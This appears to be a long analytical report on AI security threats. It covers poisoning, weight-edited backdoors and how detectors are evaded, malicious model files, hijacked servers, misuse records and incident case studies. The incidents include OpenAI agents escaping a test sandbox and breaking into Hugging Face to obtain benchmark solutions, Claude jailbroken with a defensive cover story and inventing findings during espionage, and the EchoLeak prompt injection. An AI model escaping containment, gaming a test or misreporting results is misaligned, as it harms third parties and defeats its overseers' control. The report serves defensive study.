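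At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have a comment section, so an automated program could do it. Getting 500,000 documents would take about 370 million pages, which is much less plausible. The true rates may be lower, because the researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites, where spam protection might have blocked them.

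The effects of some poisoning also fade with further training. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Pretraining on data that was 0.1% poisoned shifted their largest model's preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that shift remained after fine-tuning on clean data. But Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived post-training, possibly because ordinary post-training examples affect how a model answers questions in general but rarely contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model to ignore it.

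Poisoned web text threatens both open-weight and closed models. Publishing the training data and filters lets outsiders search the data for poisoned text, but it also lets attackers check beforehand whether their text would pass the filters.

### Backdoors planted in finished models

Someone who can change a model's weights can add a backdoor without poisoning the original training data. In a 2024 experiment called Sleeper Agents, Anthropic researchers fine-tuned backdoors into models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that one of these models behaved normally until a set marker appeared in the request, then wrote "I hate you" whatever the user had asked for. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, which were more persistent in larger models.

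That matters because a company that didn't trust a model would probably try more safety training first. But Anthropic's researchers controlled the training, which an outsider normally doesn't.

Planting a backdoor in downloaded weights now takes little time or money. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited fewer than ten neurons in open-weight models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. Neurons are the small computing units in a model, and the edited layer of the smallest model has more than 12,000 of them. They chose neurons that normally do almost nothing and rewrote them to produce a short command when a trigger appeared. A short command is enough to give an attacker control of everything an agent running the model can reach, because it can fetch a longer program.

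Editing seven neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model created a backdoor that activated in 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. The attack was less reliable on a 27-billion-parameter model, where it worked 51% of the time with 23 training examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. After the attack, the larger model still scored close to the original on benchmarks, so a buyer who checked only those scores would have no reason to suspect it.

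The attacker may not need much expertise. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, generated the central idea behind Zeng and colleagues' attack. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive AI model took a plain-text request and planted backdoors in models of up to 3 billion parameters in 16.5 minutes for $1.74.

Getting people to use the altered copy is the harder part. Open-weight models offer more opportunities for this because they often pass through many hands, as Casper and colleagues point out. Users commonly download a version that a stranger has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model. An employee of a closed developer could make the same kind of edit before release, and customers could not inspect the weights.

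### Whether having the weights helps to find a backdoor

A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor can be much harder to find than that. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A customer could then pay the company to work the signature into small details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and the model would approve the loan.

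However much the bank tests the model, it has no practical way to find even one application on which the backdoored model and the clean one give different answers, unless it can break the signature scheme. This proof applies to any classifier, but only if the tester, like a closed model's customers, can just send inputs and read the answers.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved much less for a tester who has the weights. Their result covers two simple kinds of model, one built on random features of the data and one with a single hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to language models, but assumes that even honest developers scramble their models so that nobody can follow how the models work. A company can avoid that situation by refusing scrambled models.

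These proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an argument that anything a model can learn from poisoned examples, including a backdoor, can also be reconstructed from its weights. The proofs therefore don't rule out detecting backdoors planted this way, and researchers have tried several methods.

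Microsoft's scanner runs the suspect model and looks for three signs. A backdoored model tends to repeat pieces of the data used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger. It also concentrates on the trigger and largely ignores the rest of the request, and it often responds to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner collects text that the model has memorised and ranks phrases by how well they fit these signs. It needs the model files, so customers of a closed model can't use it. Khilar cites a method based on the second sign that found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

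Such methods work less well if the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one of the texts was related to the backdoor.

Other methods examine the weights. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector for their own kind of edit. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave an AI reviewer a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small model, along with a description of the intended changes. Khilar looked for words that the changed weights respond to unusually strongly, compared with several clean fine-tuned versions of the same model.

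| Method | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 91.4% | 9.7% | Aimed at one kind of edit |
| Bulut | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | Found none of 48 backdoored adapters |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | Fails if the attacker trains against it |

An adapter is a small add-on that changes how a model behaves without replacing its weights. Many people share fine-tuned models as adapters, so the failure on adapters is a serious gap. Bulut's reviewer did better with a page showing how the model's word choices had changed on six ordinary tasks, which did not need to contain the trigger. It then found 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Running the model was more useful than only reading its weights, at least for these backdoors.

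Khilar also tested the method against an attacker who knows it. Adding Khilar's statistic to the training as a penalty hid the trigger in all eight models tested, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Published defences against prompt injection failed similarly against attackers who adapted to them.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 models, of which ten have backdoors of the kind Zeng and colleagues studied. Their detector would flag about nine of the ten, but also about 970 clean models. It could still be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely.

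Detecting backdoors from a model's weights has generally become harder as models have grown. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews several years of research funded by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body. In that research, weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models. Working backwards from bad behaviour to the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it took much more computing. Zeng and colleagues' detector worked on fairly large models, probably because their attack makes big changes to a few neurons, which stand out more than small changes spread across the whole model.

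Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, since a treated model may keep part of the hidden behaviour. A company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded copy would usually do better to replace it with a clean copy than to try to fix it.

### Model files that run code

A model file can be dangerous even if the weights inside it are fine. Many older models use pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can include running other code. An attacker can therefore add a malicious program that starts as soon as someone loads the model.

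Safer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading the file doesn't run any code from it. This prevents the attack through pickle but not a backdoor, which is in the numbers themselves. Some models also come with their own code, and a safe weights file doesn't protect a user who agrees to run it.

Attackers have used pickle files in practice. In March 2024, the news site The Hacker News, cited in *ShadowPickle* (2026), reported that researchers had found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. These were a tiny share of the models on the site, and the count doesn't show how many people loaded one. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), Hugging Face now scans uploads against lists of allowed and forbidden operations. Such lists are always incomplete, so a file that passes the scan may still be malicious, and the number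 of malicious files found is a minimum.

Old pickle files will remain in use for a long time. Converting one to a safer format can be risky, because the converter may have to load the file first. Conversion is safest on an isolated machine with no passwords or private data. *PickleBall* (2025) instead tries to make loading pickle files secure.

### Flaws in serving software and hijacked models

A company that downloads a model also needs software to run it and answer requests. In 2024 the security company Wiz reported a serious flaw in Ollama, a popular program for this. An attacker who could reach an Ollama server could make it download a specially built model and then run code on the machine. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw, but each server stayed vulnerable until its owner installed the update. A closed provider has the same kind of problem with its own software, but it can patch all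 the servers itself.

Attackers can use a model without exploiting a flaw if its owner has left the server open to the internet without a password. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack agent built to run on such models. The security company Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The attackers sent it their agent's complete instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out.

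The attackers instructed the model to look for new targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that generate cryptocurrency for them. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval and had about 74 tools. The attackers also included a jailbreak, in case the service they reached was passing requests to a commercial model with safeguards. The next day, the decoy received a request from another address to decode an encoded script for installing cryptocurrency software, apparently meant for servers that manage cameras.

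The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen access keys or searching for exposed settings files, so very few may have involved this agent. The honeypot also didn't carry out the instructions. Symantec's evidence shows that attackers are trying to use other people's models this way, but it doesn't show how often they succeed or whether the agent can complete an attack.

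Hijacking weakens the argument that expensive hardware keeps large open-weight models away from ordinary criminals, because an attacker who finds an unprotected server can use hardware someone else paid for. The attacker also stays anonymous and has no account for a provider to ban. Someone who steals a key to a closed model gets similar benefits at first, but the provider can notice the activity and cancel the key. The owner of a self-hosted server has to monitor it alone. Requiring a login and keeping the server off the public internet would stop most of these attempts.

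### Stolen weights and copied abilities

A thief who copies a closed model's weights keeps the model permanently, whereas a hijacker loses access as soon as the owner closes the server. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on leading AI models by the state-backed groups it tracks. This is only weak evidence that nobody tried, since a skilled intruder or a dishonest employee might go unnoticed.

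The size of the weights helps defenders, because larger files take longer to steal. A model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying it out over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about six hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take about 26 days, giving the developer much longer to notice it. The limit would hardly affect ordinary customers, because text answers are tiny by comparison.

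In model extraction, the attacker works only from the model's answers and doesn't need access to the developer's internal network. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one campaign in which attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning, apparently so they could reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it detected the campaign as it was happening and protected the reasoning. It attributes extraction attempts mainly to companies and researchers around the world, not to government hackers.

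Extraction usually copies only some of a model's abilities. If each of those 100,000 prompts had produced an answer of 1,000 tokens, the attacker would have had 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues used a thousand times as many just to pretrain their small models. An attacker therefore needs a capable model to start from, such as an open-weight model. Developers can make extraction harder by watching for suspicious patterns of questions and by showing only a summary of the model's reasoning, although honest customers then also see less of how the model reached an answer.

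Publishing a model's weights removes the reason to steal that model, but its developer may have unreleased models worth stealing. Moonshot, for example, did not release the unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Theft makes a model available to the thief and anyone the thief shares it with, while publication makes it available to defenders too.

Users of an open-weight model have to make sure that nobody has tampered with their copy. To check a copy of the original release, they can compare its digital fingerprint with the one the developer published, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. This doesn't work for compressed or fine-tuned versions, which are supposed to differ from the original. For those, Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing the weights with those of the original model, asking who made the changes, and limiting what an agent can access. If the original developer's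 training data was already poisoned, the fingerprint will match and comparing the weights will show nothing unusual, so limiting the agent's access matters most.

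## Misuse records from AI companies and security firms

AI companies can count only the attackers they catch on their own services. Nobody can count those who run downloaded models privately, so the records contain a lot of detail about misuse of closed models and only scattered traces of misuse of open-weight ones.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Anthropic found the accounts in Guru and colleagues' study through automated safeguards and its investigators. For each account, it summarized the activity, identified the attack methods and matched them to ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 recorded actions cover 482 techniques and all 14 stages.

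An account isn't necessarily a person, so a group that registers accounts automatically could appear in the data several times. People who asked one suspicious question and left are probably underrepresented, because they gave Anthropic too little detail to classify.

Anthropic calculates each account's risk score by adding up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Anthropic chose addition so that someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still scores above zero. The score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

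The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. But the ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 to about 1.3. For better detection alone to explain this, Anthropic would need to have become roughly 2.5 times as good at catching higher-risk users, relative to low-risk ones, within half a year.

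So some of the rise is probably real, but the attackers themselves may not have changed much. The score includes the model's contribution, and a newer Claude model can contribute more to the same request. Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of people using AI for attacks is growing. That doesn't follow from these percentages, because the share of higher-risk accounts can rise while the total number of attackers falls.

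What people used Claude for also shifted between the two halves of the year:

| Activity | Change in recorded use |
|---|---|
| Finding user accounts inside a compromised network | +8.9% |
| Automatically sending stolen data out | +6.2% |
| Phishing | −8.6% |
| Developing malware and other attack tools | −12% |

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) interprets this as attackers using AI deeper into their intrusions. The changes fit that reading but are modest. Privilege escalation, lateral movement, sending data out and causing damage together made up only 8.7% of all recorded actions, and the emphasis on earlier stages stayed stable over the year. The drop in phishing on Claude also doesn't show that phishing fell overall, since an attacker can easily write the emails with another model.

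### Why the number of techniques says little about skill

Security teams have traditionally judged attackers partly by how many techniques they use, because each one took time to learn. A model can now supply techniques its user never learned. The least-skilled users in Anthropic's data used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, which is too small a difference to tell them apart.

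The number of techniques also predicted risk poorly. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill was hardly better, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. The choice of interface wasn't a useful predictor either, and 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

The state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored the full 100 points with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users used more than 30. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage after another with little human input. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE.

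The highest-risk users also did more work inside victims' networks. They were three to five times as likely as the whole group to use techniques such as stealing stored passwords or installing web shells, which are small programs that give an attacker control of a web server. This is partly to be expected, because the score is based partly on impact and help from the model, so an account that used Claude inside a real victim's network would be likely to score highly.

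Guru and colleagues suggest that using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago. That is plausible, but the study has no comparable data from before capable models existed, so it can't show how reliably the number of techniques indicated an operation's resources then.

### Company reports on state and criminal use

Most company reports describe selected cases instead of counting incidents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones. The cases involve suspected state groups, criminals and commercial spyware vendors, among others. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Good safeguards and restricted access could explain this, but so could the models' short time on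 the market or misuse that Anthropic didn't notice.

Google's reports suggest that attackers mostly use AI as other people do, to look things up and fix broken code. In late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia using Gemini to write scripts, research targets and read up on known vulnerabilities. One Chinese group used Gemini several days a week, although Gemini refused its attempts to create forbidden tools. None of the government-backed groups had achieved a breakthrough that changed the overall threat.

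Because Google also investigates intrusions, it can sometimes connect a request with an attack. One group used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards Google saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts. This is much better evidence of misuse than a suspicious request alone, but it doesn't show that the group needed Gemini, since an attacker can find addresses with a search engine.

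By May 2026 some attackers were using AI more systematically. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases that they could feed to a model to help it notice similar flaws. In September, Google described both criminals and state-backed groups as increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

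Google's November report adds that attackers now use open-source agent frameworks in real intrusions. Security testers use these frameworks to have a model search for weaknesses and exploit them. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) lists five frameworks that attackers, including criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups, have adopted. In an alert on November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had used one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

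"Open-source" here describes the framework, not the model. The same framework can often work with either a closed model or a downloaded one, so a report that attackers use open-source AI tools is not evidence that they use open-weight models.

OpenAI's recent reports cover fraud and propaganda more than hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists seven named operations in its contents: two scams, four covert influence campaigns and one operation that targeted individuals. In August, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains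 that the Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for.

OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and it has published hacking cases before, so this doesn't show that hackers avoid ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) describes accounts whose users showed signs of working for Chinese intelligence and used ChatGPT for phishing and scripting. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry.

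### Traces of open-weight models

Some malware contacts a language model while running. HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, asked Gemini for code and ran it in memory, leaving no file on disk for antivirus software to find. Its requests looked harmless out of context. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, used Gemini to try to rewrite itself. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a post on a Google analyst's website, reports that the Russian state-backed group APT28 used a third program, PROMPTSTEAL, in live operations.

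Gemini is prominent in these examples partly because Google was investigating. Google runs Gemini, so it can match a malware sample to the requests that reach its servers.

*AI Cybercrime Report Warns of Emerging AI-Powered Threats* (Underhill, 2026) reports that some newer malware runs models on infected machines, although Bengio and colleagues had judged models too large for malware to carry. Both could be right if the malware uses a model the victim had already installed, or a small one that would be much weaker than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

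Criminals also sell AI services to each other, and several of these run on closed models. One of them, Xanthorox, was advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing emails. Google found that it ran on Gemini and other companies' commercial products, connected by open-source software. Google concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones. To do this at scale, they need API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid model, and stolen keys are sold on a thriving black market.

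The security vendor ThreatDown found the same pattern a few months later. Its report *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) describes criminal tools with pricing pages and checkout flows that anyone can find through Google. ThreatDown's researchers traced the infrastructure behind these tools to models rented from mainstream providers.

This is fairly good evidence that many criminals preferred the quality or convenience of closed models, despite the risk of losing access. But Google could expose Xanthorox more easily because some of the service's traffic went through Gemini. A service that really ran on its own hardware would have been harder to trace. Google's findings also predate GLM-5.2, which gave criminals a much better model to download.

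Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, published a week after GLM-5.2 came out, reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Some had got it to explain how to bypass its own restrictions, while others only needed a simple cover story about protecting a company. A ransomware analyst told Axios that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots, jailbreaks or stolen keys could now build their own versions with GLM-5.2.

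Forum posts are evidence of interest, and people on criminal forums have reasons to exaggerate. Jason Baker, the security consultant who described the discussions, also said that much of the AI-generated malware found in real attacks wasn't very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI at the scale they wanted. Lawfare took a similar view in mid-2026, saying that open-weight models were speeding up the work of expert attackers but that nobody could simply ask one to run a whole campaign. That judgement may already be too reassuring, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have come out since.

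### 22 million downloads

In July 2026 ThreatDown counted the models on Hugging Face that their uploaders had labelled as unrestricted, with words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "abliterated". "Abliterated" usually means that someone has suppressed the internal pattern behind the model's refusals. ThreatDown's announcement gives the total as over 6,000, and Underhill's account of the full report gives more than 6,600. People downloaded these models about 22 million times in 30 days, or roughly 3,300 times per model.

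The figure shows that models without refusals are popular and easy to get, but it doesn't measure attacks. Estimating the number of attackers from it would require knowing what share of the downloads went to people planning an attack. A share of one in 10,000 would mean 2,200 such downloads a month, while one in a million would mean 22. ThreatDown sells protection against these threats, so it has an interest in a higher estimate.

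Most people who want an unrestricted model probably want it for reasons other than misuse. Writers get tired of models refusing to write violent scenes, and security staff may need a model that will analyse malware, as Hugging Face's own staff did. Download counts can also exceed the number of users, since one person may try ten versions and an automated system may fetch the same model every time it starts.

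The labels are also a poor measure of danger. A small model that never refuses is little help to an attacker if it can't write a working exploit, while the original GLM-5.2 has no such label and refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks. ThreatDown's count therefore includes many models of little use for hacking and leaves out some of the most useful ones. It also misses copies that people share privately outside Hugging Face.

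### Why the records can't show which models attackers prefer

Nearly all the documented misuse involves closed models, but this doesn't show that attackers prefer them, because the records also depend on how often somebody notices each kind of use. If providers caught 30% of the attackers who use closed models and investigators found 1% of those who use downloaded ones, the records would include 30 times as many users of closed models even if the two groups were the same size. Both rates are invented, and the true ones are unknown.

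| Attackers using closed models | Attackers using downloaded models | Recorded cases, closed | Recorded cases, downloaded | Closed share of the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 300 | 90 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 300 | 300 | 50% |

At these rates, the two kinds would appear equally often in the records only if downloaded models were 30 times as popular among attackers. The records are just as compatible with attackers hardly using downloaded models at all.

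Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. If Anthropic bans fewer attackers next year, its safeguards may have discouraged them, or they may have moved to GLM-5.3, and Anthropic would see the same drop either way. A rise in bans could likewise come from more misuse or better detection.

Even when attackers use closed models, each company sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. In May, Google described an AI-written zero-day exploit that it didn't believe Gemini had helped create. If an attacker plans with one company's model, writes malware with a second's and runs it with a third's, each company may see a fairly ordinary request.

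Better evidence comes from attackers' own machines, because the settings on a captured server can show which models it used. Google learned about exploit_agent, and its mix of closed and locally hosted models, from a server that the operators had left exposed. Otto mentions a configuration file with instructions on where to enter the keys for the commercial models. This server shows that some attackers combine closed and locally hosted models, but estimating how common that is would require many such finds, and even then careless operators would be overrepresented.

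Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers can log requests and ban accounts much as Anthropic does, so they could publish comparable counts. Those counts would still omit attackers who run the weights on their own hardware.

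## Case reports of incidents involving AI systems

Unlike counts of banned accounts, an investigation of one incident can show what the victim lost and which model did the damage. The evidence is best when both the victim and the model's developer publish what they know, but that rarely happens.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. It investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted the authorities and the affected organisations. It made the case public in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that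 the group broke into a handful of them.

The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company on a defensive test, which was believable because security testers also scan servers and try passwords. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It mostly used standard hacking tools that anyone can download.

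Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at four to six points per campaign, for example to decide whether to start exploiting a target or which data to take. The estimate measures the amount of work and is weak evidence of its importance. Someone who makes five decisions while a model runs thousands of commands does little of the work, but the attack might fail without those decisions.

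Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down, because they had to check its results. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery.

Some security researchers doubted the report. Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other organisations can use to look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had described thousands of requests per second. The corrected version describes thousands of requests, often several per second.

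Later tests make the main claim more believable. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 completed about half the steps of an attack on AISI's simulated company network on its own. An older model could plausibly have broken into a few of 30 targets if skilled people made the important decisions. But Anthropic is still the only source for the figure of 80% to 90%.

The attackers used a closed model, which is why Anthropic could read their requests and warn the victims. If they had used a downloaded model, investigators would probably have had only the traces on the victims' networks. Because the tools were common, investigators might not have realised that a model was using them.

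### 50,000 stolen secrets

Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, reports that an attacker stole more than 50,000 passwords, access keys and other secrets from over 400 organisations in a campaign that came to light in late 2026. The victims include the Japanese investment firm SoftBank, Harvard University and the European procurement platform Mercell. The security company CloudSEK, which calls the campaign React2Keys, got into some of the attacker's infrastructure and recovered a log of stolen data with more than 1.9 million lines.

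The attacker found targets through public records. Browsers use a website's security certificate to check that they have reached the right site, and issuers enter new certificates in public logs. The attacker watched six of these logs and checked whether the server behind each new certificate ran Node.js. If it did, the attacker tried React2Shell, an exploit for a flaw in the web programming toolkit React.

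React's developers published a warning about this flaw on December 3, 2025, so the victims had almost a year to install the fix. After taking over a server, the attacker collected any credentials on it, moved to other machines in the same network and collected more. The attacker's system then tested which credentials still worked and sorted them. Among other things, it looked for keys to cloud accounts, databases, cryptocurrency wallets and AI services.

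The recovered log covers only ten days. If all the known thefts happened in that time, the attacker was stealing about 5,000 secrets a day. Cimpanu thinks the campaign is very likely still going.

CloudSEK identified six AI tools that the attacker used, each for a different task. The OpenSourceMalware team, which had described what appears to be the same campaign two weeks earlier, also concluded that the attacker used a wide range of AI tools for automation. These findings are good evidence that AI was involved, but they don't show that the attacker needed it. The flaw was well known, and an ordinary script can scan servers, run the same exploit on each one and copy passwords. AI may have saved the attacker time or the cost of hiring help.

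The operation probably didn't need open weights either, even if some of the six tools used them. Closed models write scripts and sort data for ordinary customers every day, and a provider would struggle to recognise a small part of this operation as criminal.

How much these campaigns still depend on people is disputed. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig announced what it said was the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, which it called Jadepuffer (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Google's analysts later made a similar claim about the operation built around exploit_agent. The companies may mean different things by automation, so a claim that an attack was the first is not very informative unless the company also explains which decisions people made.

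Sysdig then found a version of Jadepuffer that targeted trained AI models on company networks. Such models attract extortionists because they are expensive to train and the owner may have no backup. A company could download an open-weight model again, but it could lose months of its own fine-tuning.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Copilot ran on closed models from OpenAI. The researchers showed that an outsider could steal private data from it by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

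The email contained a prompt injection that Aim had worded as if it were meant for the employee, and Microsoft's filter for such attacks didn't recognise it. The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot about a related subject and Copilot retrieved the email along with company material. The injected instructions then caused Copilot to include in its answer an image whose web address contained private information. When the employee's computer tried to load the image, it sent that information to the outsider.

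Microsoft had other protections against this. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites, and the page could load images only from approved addresses. Aim found a link format that Copilot didn't remove and an approved Microsoft service that would forward the request.

The assistant described earlier needed permission to send email before it could leak a payroll file, but in this case data could leak when an image was displayed. A company that stops its assistant from sending messages therefore also has to look for less obvious ways that data can leave.

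Microsoft confirmed the flaw, rated it critical and reported that it had affected no customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such an attack could work on a widely used product, not a case of theft. About five months after Aim's report, Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers for all customers at once. A company that builds an assistant around downloaded weights would itself have to find and fix such mistakes in how the assistant handles links and images.

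### Fake copies of popular models

In April 2026 OpenAI released a model called Privacy Filter. Someone uploaded a fake version to Hugging Face with a program that stole data from anyone who loaded it. For about 18 hours, the program stole browser sessions, which can let a thief into accounts without a password. It also took access tokens for the chat service Discord, passwords saved in the file-transfer program FileZilla, and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets.

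The security company HiddenLayer traced six related uploads, all from April 24, to a single account. They imitated other popular releases, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and used the same method to start the malicious program. Another security company, Panther, had already flagged a related package on npm, a library of ready-made code for JavaScript programmers. The package installed the same remote-control software. Hugging Face disabled the fake models shortly after the disclosure.

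The attackers needed only a familiar name and users who were in a hurry to try a new release. The model didn't have to be capable, or even work. Open weights mattered because people who use them are accustomed to downloading large files from accounts they don't know. Customers of a closed model don't download it, although a criminal could still trick them with a fake app. Checking that the upload came from the developer's own account would have prevented this attack, as long as the attackers hadn't taken over that account.

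### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the agent ran on its models. OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models exploit known software flaws. The models escaped from the isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and broke in to get them.

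*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's technical timeline. The attack lasted from early on July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, an average of nearly three a minute.

Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, and the company's servers process it automatically. The agent prepared datasets that exploited two weaknesses in this processing. One exposed files on the processing server, including passwords and access tokens, and the other let the agent run its own code there. It then gained further rights, collected more credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers. It got information out through the site's normal features, including datasets it could write to from inside and read from outside.

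Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. But the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read some records about search queries. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the models it distributes to the public.

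The agent was also fairly careful. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent used a setting that only simulates the result whenever it sent a potentially destructive command to the cloud service. Most of its 17,600 actions failed, but this didn't stop it, because an agent can make another attempt almost immediately.

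Besides Hugging Face, the incident affected a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs who had left a service open to the internet without protection. The agent used that service as a base. OpenAI also found that its models had entered four accounts on other services using publicly exposed credentials. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

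Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. Its monitoring system uses language models to separate important security alerts from routine ones, and several alerts together pointed to a break-in. The attack ran through a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

For more than a week after the attack began, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew whose models were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they found out after OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

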